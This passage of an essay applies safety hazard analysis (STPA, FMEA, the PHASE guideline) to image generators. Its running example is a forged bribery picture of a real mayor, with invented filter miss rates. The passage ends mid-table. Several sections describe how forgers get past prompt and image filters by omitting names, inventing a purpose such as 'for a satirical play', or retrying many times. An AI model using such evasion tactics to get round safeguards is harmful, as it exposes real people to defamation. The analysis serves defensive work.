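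The researchers found this problem with both methods. It appears in the FMEA as unintended behaviour by the filter, and in the STPA as a filter design that leads to a hazard. To find it, they needed only to know that the filtering step existed and to ask what else it might remove, without any knowledge of the model's internal representations.

### Faults between teams

Across the three scopes, the researchers listed 47 unsafe control actions using STPA and 47 failure modes using FMEA. The equal totals are a coincidence, and the lists only partly overlap. Both include filters that remove too much or too little. The STPA also revealed faults in communication between teams that the FMEA did not, such as the late filtering requirement.

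The FMEA nearly found some of them. Its row for the missing privacy filter lists "no requirement to filter" as the cause. But after recording and scoring that cause, the analyst doesn't have to find out who should have issued the requirement, who was waiting for it or when it was due. STPA treats the requirement as a control action with a sender and a recipient, so the analyst has to ask whether it could come too late and why.

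*Beyond the ML Model* suggests that earlier research paid little attention to faults of this kind because most assessments examine a single model and companies usually keep their internal processes confidential. An outside researcher can test a public image generator thousands of times without learning that the team responsible for its filters received the instructions a week after launch.

The researchers found FMEA especially thorough for analysing a process, because an analyst has to examine every step. Data engineers could do an FMEA of their own filtering work using what they already know, whereas an STPA needs someone who understands how several teams and models fit together. The researchers recommend starting STPA earlier, because relationships within a system are often harder to change than individual components or steps.

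The comparison of the two methods was not controlled, because the same person led both sets of analyses from the same material, and ideas from one could easily have influenced the other. STPA focuses on who instructs whom, so it is unsurprising that it found more faults between teams. A separate group that spent the same number of hours brainstorming might also have found some of these hazards. The study does show that someone outside a development team can use either method to produce specific, checkable concerns about an opaque system.

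### What PHASE added

Rismani and colleagues had applied STPA unchanged in 2023. For PHASE, they also looked at two medical systems and wrote a guideline for people without training in system safety. They concluded that STPA's basic steps needed only a few adaptations for machine learning.

PHASE divides losses into three kinds: safety-critical losses, such as death or property damage; performance-related losses, such as lost time or reputation; and sociotechnical losses, such as the loss of privacy or justice. None of the image generator's losses is safety-critical. Losses of creativity, diversity and accessibility count as sociotechnical, and losses of efficiency, quality and reputation count as performance-related.

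PHASE keeps STPA's broad definition of a loss but directs analysts to regulations, research with affected communities, and published lists of the harms that algorithms can cause, to help them find losses that engineers might otherwise overlook. One such list includes harm to how society represents a group, unfair allocation of resources, worse service for some users, damage to personal relationships, and harm to society as a whole. The image case in PHASE still uses its original six losses, none of which is specific to people who appear in fake pictures.

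PHASE also allows for controllers whose roles change with how people use a system. Its clearest example is a program under development at a Dutch hospital to warn doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. If doctors may ignore the warning, it is feedback and the doctor sits at the top of the control structure. If the hospital requires doctors to act on the warning, the same program, making the same calculations, constrains what they do and moves above them in the diagram.

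The PHASE guideline divides unsafe control actions into three kinds. Some result from a malfunction, as when an insulin pump releases too little insulin. Others result from poor design decisions or misuse, such as an unsuitable filter threshold. The rest result from poor coordination, for example when developers receive the wrong safety requirements or have no time to act on them before a launch. Giving coordination its own category makes it harder for an analyst to overlook the kind of fault found with STPA in 2023.

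Finally, analysts using PHASE consider how a system's capabilities may change. A machine-learning system's control actions may change over time, and a generative model may develop abilities that create new ones. The people around it can also change, for instance by evaluating the model differently. Rismani and colleagues therefore recommend updating the analysis, particularly when the control structure changes.

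The analysis of the image generator already needs such an update. It covers a product with one filter for the prompt and another for the finished image, used by a filmmaker who supplies only text. OpenAI's current product also accepts pictures from users and screens them before generation. An analyst would have to add the upload and its filter to the control structure, then work out what could happen if that filter missed a photograph of someone who hadn't agreed to appear in the generated image.

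## Where should the system boundary be drawn?

An analyst can divide a text-to-image tool by its parts (such as the training data, the model and the interface), by the stages of its development, or by the groups of people who build and use it. *Beyond the ML Model* mentions these options and warns that the results can differ drastically depending on the choice. The boundary also determines which people are inside the system, and so affects which hazards they could prevent.

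### PHASE's three criteria

The PHASE guideline tells analysts to choose a boundary by considering what the system's designers control, what the analyst knows, and what the analysis is for.

PHASE draws the system boundary around what designers can control, a criterion it takes from STPA. In machine learning, this includes data preparation, model design, the training process and the computers it needs, testing, the combination of several models in one product, and interface design. These are all decisions that people make before or around the model, and they do not include what the model learns.

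The boundary depends partly on what the analyst knows, because nobody can map the instructions and feedback within a team without knowing how the team works. It also depends on the purpose of the analysis, which may come from a law or a company policy. For example, a company that has to show it may legally use its training pictures needs a boundary that includes data collection and processing, but it can leave filmmakers out.

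These criteria can conflict, and PHASE does not rank them. Suppose an election regulator wants to know how forged pictures of candidates reach voters. For that purpose, the boundary should extend to publication. But the provider has little control over a picture once a user has downloaded it, and the regulator may not know how the provider set its filters.

*Beyond the ML Model* covers data processing, product integration and the storyboard because the researchers had the most public and shareable information about those stages. It leaves out how developers design and evaluate the model, and encourages others to study this. That was sensible for a demonstration, but the stages an analyst knows most about are not necessarily the most dangerous. If a company publishes a detailed account of its data filters and nothing about its tests, outsiders will mostly find hazards in its data filters.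 An analyst can reduce this bias by including the unknown stages inside the boundary and marking them as unknown.

### The argument for one specific output

PHASE chooses its boundary for the image generator by ruling out two others. A boundary should enclose something that designers, users or automated agents can control. Developers choose a model's architecture and training data but not the representations it learns, so a boundary drawn tightly around the model encloses mostly things that nobody can directly change. An analyst might find a hazard there, such as a learned association between a nationality and violence, but no control action that would remove it.

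Defining the system as "use of the demo" includes the people who use the tool, but it is too broad for the analyst to tell who could prevent a given hazard. These users include illustrators, teachers making worksheets and people forging news pictures, who have different aims, audiences and chances of noticing a mistake.

PHASE puts the system boundary around making and publishing one specific output, such as a filmmaker's video for a client. The analyst then knows who gives the instructions, who selects the images and who sees the result. The filmmaker can discard a misleading frame, and the client can reject the storyboard before the public sees anything. The analyst can examine how each of these decisions could go wrong.

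Opacity need not keep an analyst from drawing a boundary around the model, provided that the boundary includes the people who choose its data, design and tests. The work of making a model is different from the trained model, and PHASE draws boundaries around that work in other cases. One of its boundaries for the artificial pancreas covers the design and training of the dosing program, where a developer writes the reward and builds the simulated patients. Another covers the development of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. One hazard within that boundary is that the developers do not understand how the model makes its predictions.

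The argument against "use of the demo" is stronger, but it shows only that a boundary must be specific, not that it must be small. "All the pictures that a newspaper's art desk publishes in a year" is also specific, because the analyst could name the editors who commission the pictures and the person who can withdraw one. This boundary would contain thousands of pictures, so the analyst could look for patterns that can't be seen in any single picture.

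The reasoning also changed between versions of the guideline. The first version, which Rismani and colleagues posted in October 2024, already contains the warning about learned representations in its account of boundaries. For the use of an AI system, it recommends boundaries within which users control their own interaction with the system, including whether to use it at all. The comparison with "use of the demo" was added in the later revision.

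In 2023 the researchers explained the storyboard boundary by the information they had, and later added an explanation based on controllability. The later explanation may still be right, but nobody chose this boundary by comparing how controllable the same hazard was under several candidate boundaries.

### Following the effects or following the control

Fairness researchers had already criticised drawing the system boundary around the model, for another reason. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst et al., 2019) describes five mistakes that computer scientists make when they try to build fair systems. One of them, the framing trap, is failing to model the entire system over which a social requirement, such as fairness, has to hold.

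Suppose a provider tests its generator with the prompt "a surgeon" and gets equal numbers of men and women. A hospital's art director then uses the tool for a recruitment campaign and selects only the images of men. The campaign is one-sided even though the model passed a fairness test. To avoid the framing trap, the analyst has to include the art director's choice in the system boundary.

Selbst and his co-authors would therefore agree with PHASE that a boundary around the model is too narrow, but for a different reason. They object that it leaves out people whose decisions shape the outcome, whereas the concern in PHASE is that it contains too little that anybody can control. These reasons can lead to different boundaries when a picture's effects spread beyond anyone's control. If strangers copy a frame from the filmmaker's video and present it as news, an analyst trying to avoid the framing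 trap would include that use in the system. An analyst looking for controllable hazards might draw the boundary at the client's approval, because nobody in the production can withdraw the picture after that.

In STPA, the analyst can name harm to readers as a loss even if the readers are outside the boundary, and then ask what state of the system would expose them to that harm. A realistic frame with no mark of its origin might be such a state. The filmmaker could prevent it by adding a visible label, although a stranger might crop the label out.

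### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, took the criticism further in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that whether an output is harmful often depends on context that the model doesn't have. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks people into handing over passwords or money. A language model may write the same persuasive email for a criminal as for an honest marketing department. The danger comes from the link the criminal adds and from who receives the email. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, for example in the software that scans incoming email.

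The argument also applies to the picture of a crowd outside a bank, which becomes a forgery only when somebody presents it as news. Platforms that host the forgery have information the model lacks, including the caption, the account and how fast the post is spreading.

However, the conclusion depends on the hazard. A sexual picture of a real person made without their consent can violate that person regardless of its caption. The model may lack information about whether the person agreed, but a provider can decide not to generate sexual pictures of real people for anyone. That rule restricts honest users far less than a ban on pictures of crowds outside banks would.

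In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose evaluating both the model and its context, using three layers of tests. The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, including its training data and filters. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system, and the systemic impact layer covers its effects on institutions and society.

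Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation to illustrate the layers. Capability tests can show whether a system is likely to produce factually incorrect material. Whether that material misleads anyone also depends on who uses the system, for what purpose, and whether the application clearly marks synthetic content. Wider damage to public knowledge or trust in the media depends on how people normally share information and whether institutions check facts. Weidinger and colleagues call capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient" because it can provide early signs of later harm but cannot establish whether a capability creates a risk in a given context.

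The layers overlap. Testers who try to make a generator produce forbidden pictures learn both what it can do and how much effort a malicious user would need. Even the capability layer includes the filters as well as the model.

A layer specifies what evaluators should measure, while a boundary and its control structure also show who could act on the result. If a test finds that most viewers overlook the label on synthetic pictures, for example, that result prevents nothing until it reaches somebody who can redesign the label. Weidinger and colleagues write that interactions between the layers are often still within developers' control, but an analyst who used that claim in a hazard analysis would have to name the developers and their means of control for each interaction.

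In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues examined how existing measures of AI's social and ethical effects relate to system components, hazards and harms. They describe the use of these measures as fragmented, with too little attention to where each measure fits in an AI system. An analyst using STPA can diagram which controller receives a measurement as feedback, and notice when none does.

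### Hazards that exist before anyone uses the tool

The best argument for analyzing the model itself is that some hazards arise before there is a user. Sexual images of children are the clearest example. Possessing them is illegal in most countries, and keeping or copying them further violates the children they show. If a developer scrapes such images from the web, the hazard exists before the model has produced anything. An analysis that begins with a client's instructions to a filmmaker would miss this hazard because the images were collected earlier.

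Other properties can be worth examining before release. Weidinger and colleagues list private information in the training data, stereotypes in the output, worse performance in some languages and the energy each output needs. The provider can test for these without knowing whether a later user will make a storyboard or a poster. The tests may serve many products built on the same model, while an analysis of one storyboard mainly helps people who make storyboards.

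These examples show that developers can't leave all safety work to the people who know how a picture will be used, but not that the system boundary should enclose only the model. For illegal pictures in the training set, the relevant boundary is around data preparation, because those pictures get in through how people choose sources, write collection programs and set filters, and the same people can keep them out.

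PHASE's system boundary covers a failure to filter illegal pictures out of a dataset, but not the earlier decisions that brought them in. An analyst concerned about these pictures would have to extend the boundary back to their collection. If another organisation collected them, the analyst should include any checks the developer makes before accepting the dataset, because the developer controls whether to use it.

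### Defining the permitted uses before the hazards

In a 2023 report for the security company Trail of Bits, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf proposed another way to deal with an open-ended system. She argued that before assessing the risks, developers should define an operational design domain, as engineers do for aircraft collision avoidance and automated driving.

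If engineers design a car to drive itself only on dry motorways, they don't have to show that it can drive itself on an icy mountain road. But they do have to make sure that it detects ice or the end of the motorway, and then stops safely or hands over to a driver who is ready.

A company could define a similar domain for a storyboard service. The service might admit only film companies with verified accounts, produce only frames that look drawn and show no real people or businesses, and let those frames circulate only within a production. An analyst could ask what enforces each condition. Registration can limit who has an account, and the company can test whether the frames look drawn. A contract might be all that keeps the frames inside the production, so the analyst should examine what happens if someone ignores it.

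A design domain can make "use of the demo" specific without reducing it to a single storyboard. The analyst could consider everything that film companies make with the service under the conditions the domain specifies. The domain does not settle which people and parts belong inside the system boundary.

Such a domain is harder to enforce for a public image generator than for a car. A car's sensors can detect rain or a motorway exit, but a prompt may contain nothing that distinguishes an illustrator from a forger. A provider that restricted its tool to storyboards would also have to turn away people who make posters, memes and product pictures. If it kept those users, a list of permitted uses would describe the provider's hopes, with little information about actual use.

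Khlaaf's proposal does address a mismatch between general-purpose systems and the methods available for analysing them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most AI risk-management standards predate the most advanced general-purpose systems and were written for narrow ones. A company that builds a storyboard service on somebody else's generator can use a design domain to make its product narrow enough for such standards, but the generator's provider still has to deal with all the other uses.

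### How much do several boundaries add?

PHASE responds to the criticism that the storyboard boundary is too narrow by arguing that analysts can draw several linked boundaries and so keep the whole system in view. Each of its three case studies has three boundaries, each with its own control diagram. A single box in one diagram can be expanded in another. For example, the storyboard diagram shows the public demo as one automated controller, while the product diagram shows the image model, two classifiers and the teams that configure them.

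| Boundary | What it covers | Controllers inside | Influences from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | The work from chosen source datasets to a finished training set | Responsible-ML team, product team, data-filtering software | People who collected the source data; lawyers who supply privacy and copyright requirements |
| Product integration | The combination of the image model and filters in a public demo | Responsible-ML team, product team, prompt classifier, image model, image classifier | People who prepared the training set; users who write prompts |
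| Storyboard | The work from the client's instructions to the viewers' response | Client, filmmaker, viewer, demo, finished video | Teams that set the demo's filters |

The training set produced within one boundary affects the model within the next, and the filmmaker uses the resulting product, so the boundaries are connected. This arrangement answers some objections to the storyboard boundary much better than others.

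Drawing both the storyboard and product boundaries works best for the filters. Suppose a filmmaker asks for a wounded soldier and the prompt filter rejects the request. Inside the storyboard boundary, the filmmaker can rephrase the prompt, use another tool or abandon the scene, but nobody can change the filter. The product boundary includes the people who can change it. With both diagrams, an analyst can trace the filmmaker's problem to a threshold and the team that set it.

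Somebody still needs to maintain the connection between the diagrams. The researchers analyzed each boundary separately, and none of the five controllers in the storyboard diagram works for the provider, so that diagram shows nobody there who could receive a complaint from the filmmaker. PHASE describes a similar gap earlier in development, where teams often build models from datasets that another group prepared at another time, without feedback between the two groups. An analyst who examines each stage separately could miss this gap unless they also check what passes from one stage to the next.

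Linked boundaries help less with uses that nobody has listed. Findings about data processing and product integration apply beyond filmmaking, since a missing safety requirement can affect everyone who uses the demo. But little in the storyboard part applies to someone who makes fake receipts or pictures for a medical leaflet. Adding stages before the storyboard describes one use more fully without covering any others.

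A provider could analyse more uses. Each STPA or FMEA took 10 to 12 hours in the 2023 study, so applying one method to 20 uses would take one person 200 to 240 hours, or five to six working weeks. A large company could spare that time. But the analysis would still cover only the uses that somebody had thought of, just as the designers of the rental cars' anti-theft device had not thought of ferries. Reports from users could add other uses, although often only after something had gone wrong.

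Cumulative effects are a more serious problem. As background to their study, the researchers mention artists' concerns that developers train models on artists' work and that the models could damage their livelihoods. A filmmaker who generates a storyboard may have decided against hiring an illustrator. If thousands do the same, illustrators may lose much of their income, even though no individual filmmaker made a mistake.

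Rismani and colleagues say that PHASE can help analysts detect hazards that result from an accumulation of different issues. PHASE therefore suits cases where a late safety requirement, an old filter and a missing check together produce a harmful picture, but it is less suited to harm from many individually acceptable pictures. Even at the product boundary, which covers every user of the demo, the hazards concern one image at a time.

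Some hazards can be defined for a whole collection of pictures. For example, nearly all the nurses in a month's output might be women although the prompts didn't specify it. A provider can count this in a sample and try to change it, so a boundary drawn around the product and its monthly output could contain both the hazard and a controller. The loss of illustrators' work is harder to bring inside any one company's boundary, because if one provider stopped offering storyboards, filmmakers could go to another.

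Linked boundaries are least helpful to people who appear in pictures without their consent. The researchers identified non-consensual sexual imagery as a possible result of poor data filtering and noted that it can damage mental health and reputation. But they did not list the people depicted as stakeholders in any of the three analyses, and they used the same six losses in all three, so adding boundaries repeats the omission.

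The analyst has to correct this by changing the losses and the stakeholders. PHASE suggests generally listing four to six losses and no more than ten, so there is room to add the loss of control over one's own likeness. The analyst could then state a hazard such as "the video shows an identifiable person who has not agreed to appear". In an ordinary production, the filmmaker could prevent that by checking for consent. If the filmmaker is abusing the picture, the provider needs another way to find out, and the person depicted may be the first to know. The control structure would then have to include that person and give them a way to report the picture to somebody who can remove it.

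## How does moving the boundary change the verdict on one hazard?

Suppose someone posts a picture online that shows a town's mayor taking an envelope of cash in a restaurant. The mayor is real and the picture looks like a photograph, but the meeting never happened. The hazard is that someone publishes a realistic false image of a real person, and the loss is the damage to the mayor's reputation.

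An analyst could draw the system boundary around the model's weights, a hosted product with two filters, one filmmaker's storyboard, or a social platform with a built-in generator. The same picture could appear in all four cases, but different people could stop it in each.

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson uses an automatic door to show how the system boundary changes the hazards. For the door alone, the obvious hazard is closing on somebody. In a building, the door might also fail to open during a fire, and on a train it might open between stations. She adds that larger systems control larger hazards. In the mayor's case, publication lies outside the two smaller boundaries, so an analyst working within them can ask only whether anything stops the model from making the picture or the product from delivering it.

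The table applies the working test for controllability to each boundary. It assumes that the provider, the filmmaker, the client and the platform company all want to prevent the hazard.

| Boundary | Controller | Action | Feedback | Process model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's weights alone | None, unless the network itself counts | Change the picture during generation | The prompt and the half-finished picture | Learned representations that nobody can reliably read | Not controllable |
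| Hosted product with two filters | The provider's teams, through the filters | Refuse the prompt or withhold the picture | The prompt and the finished picture | Learned patterns that suggest a realistic picture of a real person | Controllable only for requests that a filter recognises |
| One filmmaker's storyboard | The filmmaker and the client | Discard the picture or refuse to publish the video | The pictures made for this storyboard | Knowledge of the story, and perhaps of the mayor's face | Controllable if one of them recognises the mayor |
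| Social platform with a built-in generator | The company that runs both | Refuse, hold or label a post | The prompt, picture, caption and account | A record that its own generator made the picture | Controllable for pictures made and posted there, if the company checks them before they appear |

### The weights and the product

The weights are the network's internal numbers after training. Anyone with a copy of the weights file and a suitable computer can run the model without the provider's filters. The network may have learned the mayor's face from captioned press photographs, but it has no information about where she was that evening.

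A user can also hide the context deliberately. He could ask for a picture of a mayor accepting an envelope of donations at a charity lunch, then publish it with a caption about bribery. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn of this in *AI safety is not a model property*.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some safety measures make sense at the model level. For example, a developer might train the model not to draw the mayor at all, which would prevent the forgery whatever the caption. But a boundary drawn around the weights alone would exclude the developer who chose that training and checked the result. The verdict in the first row therefore applies to a file with nobody in charge of it, and does not settle what its developers could have done earlier.

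The hosted product has people in charge, but they need filters that check for this hazard. Both filters in *Beyond the ML Model* check for adult content. The picture of the mayor contains none because she is fully dressed, so both filters could work perfectly and still let it through.

Suppose the provider adds a rule against realistic pictures of real people in compromising scenes and trains both filters to enforce it. The filters still can't check whether the meeting happened, so they have to rely on the scene and the face. But they act in time, because they can block the picture before the user receives it and can publish it.

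### A million invented prompts

The following numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Users send the product 1,000,000 prompts, and each prompt produces one picture. In 1,000 of these prompts, users ask for a realistic false image of a real person to publish. The prompt filter misses 10% of these 1,000 prompts, and the image filter misses 20% of the resulting pictures. These percentages are the filters' false-negative rates.

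1,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 20

Twenty forgeries get through, so the filters stop 98% of them. This calculation assumes the image filter works as well on requests that got past the prompt filter as on any others, which may be wrong. For example, if developers trained both filters on the same list of famous people, neither might recognise the mayor of a small town. Suppose the filters share such blind spots, and the image filter misses 60% of the forgeries that reach it.

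1,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 60

Testing each filter separately might not reveal the difference. If testers gave the image filter pictures from all 1,000 requests, it could still miss only 200, or 20%. Those 200 could include 60 of the 100 that get past the prompt filter and 140 of the 900 it stops. The separate tests would then still give miss rates of 10% and 20%, although three times as many forgeries reach users. To find the problem, the provider has to test the image filter on the requests the prompt filter missed.

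The result also depends on how many pictures each prompt produces. The product in *Beyond the ML Model* makes 16. If the image filter had an independent 20% chance of missing each one, it would miss at least one of the 16 with a probability of

1 − 0.8¹⁶ ≈ 0.97

About 97 of the 100 prompts that got past the first filter would then yield at least one forgery, instead of 20. In practice, pictures from the same prompt resemble each other, so the filter would tend to catch or miss them together, and the number would probably be between 20 and 97.

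The filters also block harmless requests. Suppose each wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless requests that reach it (a false-positive rate of 1%). With one picture per prompt again, the prompt filter blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests, and the image filter blocks about 9,890 of the rest. Users lose about 19,880 harmless pictures, or roughly 20 for each of the 980 forgeries that the filters stop. Fewer than one in 20 of the blocked requests were for forgeries.

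Rismani and colleagues describe a filter as poorly designed if its threshold lets through too many harmful outputs or suppresses too much legitimate use. Someone still has to set those limits. A provider might consider 20 forgeries in a million prompts a good result, but just one of them could end the mayor's career.

Under the first set of assumptions, the provider can control the hazard for 980 of the 1,000 requests. For the other 20, which go through the same product, the provider has the aim and the means to prevent the hazard, but the feedback condition fails because neither filter flags a problem.

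### What the filmmaker can check

Suppose a filmmaker is making a video about corruption for a local charity. He wants a picture of a fictional mayor, and he enters five prompts that produce 16 pictures each. In one of the 80 pictures, the face closely resembles the real mayor's.

The filmmaker doesn't want to accuse the mayor of anything. He looks at every picture before he shares the storyboard, and he can discard this one. But he may live elsewhere and not know what she looks like, so he may not see the problem. The client might recognise her, but only if the filmmaker includes the picture in the storyboard. Together they can control the hazard, provided that someone who would recognise the mayor sees the picture before they publish the video.

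This supports Rismani and colleagues' choice of boundary, although only two of the three means of control they name are inside it. The filmmaker writes the prompts and decides with his client whether to publish, but the provider, who is outside the boundary, sets the safety filters.

However, the verdict applies to very few pictures. In the invented example, the filmmaker controls the 80 pictures he checks but none of the 20 forgeries, because other people requested those and he never sees them. His five prompts are 0.0005% of the million prompts. If 10,000 filmmakers were equally careful, they would cover 50,000 prompts, or 5% of the total, and the same 20 forgeries would still get through. The accident he prevents isn't among the 1,000 harmful requests, which include only those from people who wanted a forgery.

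The provider's filters also have about a one in ten chance of wrongly blocking at least one of his five prompts, given the invented false-positive rates and assuming independent errors.

### A platform with its own generator

Some social networks include an image generator, as X does with xAI's Grok. A boundary around such a platform includes the generator, its filters, the posting tools and the system that decides who sees a post, all of which one company controls.

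This company can see whether the user has captioned the picture "Mayor caught taking a bribe" or "Scene from our new play". It can also keep a record of everything its generator makes, so it doesn't need to work out from the pixels whether the picture is synthetic. Even if the mayor had taken a bribe, the company would know that this picture was not a photograph of the event.

The platform company also has more ways to act. A provider that controls only the generator and its filters may have to choose between refusing a satirist and supplying a forger. The platform company can let both make the picture, then refuse to publish it without a prominent label. Leveson describes a similar advantage in spacecraft engineering. Engineers might control a launch hazard through the spacecraft's design, the launch facilities, the procedures or the launch control system. If they consider only the spacecraft,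 they may have to make more compromises in its design.

The company has to check the picture before the post appears, because the hazard in this example is publication. Removing the post after the mayor complains may limit the damage, but it does not prevent the hazard. Such a response still belongs in a hazard analysis. Leveson and Thomas recommend setting requirements both for preventing a hazard and for what the system must do if one occurs. In their example, if two aircraft come too close together, the system must detect this and keep them from colliding.

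The company also cannot control what users publish outside its platform. Suppose users post 12 of the 20 forgeries on the platform and download the other eight to publish elsewhere. Even a perfect check at posting would stop only the 12. Users may also post forgeries there that they made with other companies' generators, and the company would have no record of those.

The wider boundary helps in this case because one company has authority over everything inside it. If the generator and the platform belonged to different companies, including both in the boundary would not let the generator's provider hold back a post. Leveson describes how the designers of a larger system can pass safety requirements down to the designers of its parts. Two separate companies may have nobody above them to set such requirements, unless a contract or a regulator does.

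### When the user wants the harm

Unlike the careful filmmaker, a second filmmaker wants to ruin the mayor. He uses the same tool, enters five prompts and looks through the same 80 pictures. He could discard the forgery, he recognises her face, he knows the meeting never happened, and he has plenty of time. He meets every condition except the goal condition, because he doesn't aim to prevent the hazard.

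His other abilities now make the hazard worse. He can pick the most convincing of 80 pictures, and knowing the town helps him notice details that would expose the forgery. The person at the centre of the diagram is now trying to cause the loss, although the control structure and control actions are the same as before.

The client may still be able to stop the filmmaker by refusing to publish the video, if the charity recognises the mayor and asks where the picture came from. If the client commissioned the smear, or the filmmaker is working alone, nobody inside the storyboard boundary has both the aim and the means to prevent publication. A viewer may recognise the forgery, but only after the video is published.

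In the hosted product, the provider still intends to stop forgeries, but a hostile user can make its feedback less informative. He might describe the mayor's hair, clothes and office without naming her. If the filters had been tested on requests that used people's names, their measured miss rates would be a poor guide to how often they miss requests like his.

A forger can also lie about his purpose. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) notes that some safety systems try to infer the context from the request itself, so users can easily invent it. For example, he can type "for a satirical play," the same words a playwright might use.

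The paper recommends checking facts about the user that are harder to fake, such as institutional affiliation or identity. A provider could, for instance, require confirmation that a user works at a theatre or newspaper before allowing realistic pictures of politicians. This would give the provider better feedback than the prompt alone, and it might make forgers easier to trace. The check would not reveal what a particular user planned to do, since a newspaper employee can also have a grudge against a politician.

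On the platform, the user's intent matters less if the company checks every generated picture before publication, because the company doesn't depend on him to report his own forgery. The verdict then depends on the company's own aim. If the company wants the traffic a scandal brings and tells its staff to let popular posts through, the hazard fails the goal condition there too, despite the company's greater means and information.

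### What a claim of control has to specify

The claim that false images of real people are controllable is incomplete unless it names a controller, a boundary and the uses it covers. For example, an analyst could say that a filmmaker who recognises the mayor and wants to protect her can keep her out of the 80 pictures for one video. A reader could check that claim, and would have no reason to apply it to pictures that other people make with the same tool.

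A claim about the hosted product needs the same information. The provider's teams can stop 980 of the 1,000 hypothetical requests only if those miss rates hold and there are no shared blind spots. The analyst also has to say whether the requests come from people who try once or from people who keep trying.

If 1,000 people each make one attempt, about 20 of them, or 2%, obtain a forgery. Now suppose that 50 people make 20 attempts each, and that every attempt still has an independent 2% chance of success. The filters let through the same average number of forgeries, but the chance that a given person obtains at least one is

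1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

About 17 of the 50 would succeed. In both cases, the provider could accurately report that its filters stop 98% of harmful requests, although in the second case a third of the people seeking a forgery would get one.

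## Can the hazard be controlled inside the model?

The PHASE guideline advises against drawing the boundary tightly around the model because developers do not choose the representations it learns. Developers may still be able to control how the model uses those representations. A user can reword a prompt, and a developer can change the weights, alter the model's internal activity or correct a picture while the model is making it. Researchers have measured how well each method works, mostly using versions of Stable Diffusion, whose weights are public. Several used version 1.4, from 2022, so their figures may not hold for current commercial products.

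### Asking for one particular picture

Most users control an image model mainly through the prompt. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, tested how well that works. They distinguish two reasons why a user may not get the picture she wants: the model may be unable to make it, or it may be able to make it but she can't find a prompt that produces it. Let R be the value to her of the best picture imaginable, M the value of the best picture the model can make, and G the value of the picture she gets. Then

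R − G = (R − M) + (M − G)

The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap.

The researchers measured the second gap alone by using goal pictures that the model had already made. They generated each picture from a random caption, showed it to a participant, and asked the participant to reproduce it with the same model in five attempts. Other people then judged how closely the attempts matched the goal picture. The study covered 10 models, including DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, with 277 participants and 554 goal pictures.

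The judges said they would be dissatisfied with 60% of the attempts and very satisfied with only 10%. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, where 50% would mean no improvement. The participants' prompts were often reasonable. For 54% of the first attempts, judges thought the prompt described the goal picture better than it described the picture the model made from it.

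Some of the improvement was probably luck. The researchers had a language model reword participants' first prompts without access to the goal or the result. This achieved 52% of the participants' improvement with the same number of attempts, and 87% with 20 attempts.

In a second study, with 500 participants and Stable Diffusion 1.4, some users chose between variations that the system suggested instead of rewording their prompts. When researchers trained the system to suggest useful variations, the last picture was better than the first in 74% of cases, compared with 55% for users who reworded prompts. Both groups used the same image model, so part of the difficulty lay in the interface.

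Poor steerability does little to protect the mayor in the bribery example. The participants had to match one picture, while a forger could use any of thousands of convincing pictures of her taking an envelope.

### Estimating what prompts can reach

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso et al., 2026) applies control theory to the same problem. It treats a conversation with a generator as a control system whose inputs are the prompts and whose output is a measurable property of the picture, such as the number of cars in it. The reachable set contains every value that some permitted prompt can produce from a given starting point. The controllable set contains the values reachable from every starting point, or from a chosen share of them, such as 90%.

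The researchers estimate these sets by sampling. They divide the possible values into N groups, draw prompts at random, and record which groups the outputs fall into. The number of samples they need from one starting point is

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

Here p is the smallest probability that matters to the analyst, and δ is the accepted risk of missing a group at least that probable. For example, pictures with between 0 and 20 objects form 21 groups. If p and δ are both 0.05, the analyst needs 118 pictures to be at least 95% confident of seeing every count that has a probability of 5% or more. To estimate the controllable set, the analyst repeats this from many starting points and keeps only the values reached from every one.

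The guarantee requires no knowledge of the model's inner workings, so it suits an opaque system. But it covers only the prompts, measurement and starting points that the analyst chose, and a forger may write different prompts. It also offers little assurance about outcomes rarer than p. Cheng and colleagues suggest that an analyst could use just two groups, safe and unsafe. If 20 pictures in a million were unsafe, the formula would require about 184,000 pictures to give 95% confidence of seeing even one unsafe picture, and somebody would have to classify them all correctly.

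In their own image experiments, the researchers requested simple properties, such as 0 to 20 examples of each of 80 kinds of object on a white background. The best model, FLUX-s, had a median error of about 3.5 objects, although its counts generally rose with the number requested. Models were worse at placing an object in a given corner and tended to put it in the centre.

The results for saturation (colour intensity) show why the word "controllable" needs care. Two models produced pictures across the whole range, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1, so asking for 80% saturation was not a reliable way to get it. *GenCtrl* describes saturation as "not controllable" in its main text, but describes these two models as "theoretically controllable" in its appendix.

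To prevent a forgery, a provider would need a model that cannot produce the forged picture from any prompt. To get closer to that, developers have to change the model itself.

### Removing a concept from the weights

A developer can train a finished model further so that it stops drawing something. In one common method, called ESD, the developer starts with words for the unwanted concept, such as "nudity" or a person's name. The model predicts the noise in a picture once with these words and once without them, and the difference shows how the words affect the picture. The developer then adjusts the weights until the words push the picture away from the concept instead of towards it. The new weights file runs like the old one.

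UCE calculates the weight changes directly with a formula and is designed to preserve concepts that the developer lists. SalUn first identifies the weights that matter most for the unwanted concept, then mainly changes those.

*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) reports how these methods perform on a benchmark with 20 kinds of object and 50 artistic styles. A classifier checks whether the removed object still appears and whether the model can still draw everything else.

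| Method | Removed object no longer recognised | Other objects still recognised | Styles still recognised |
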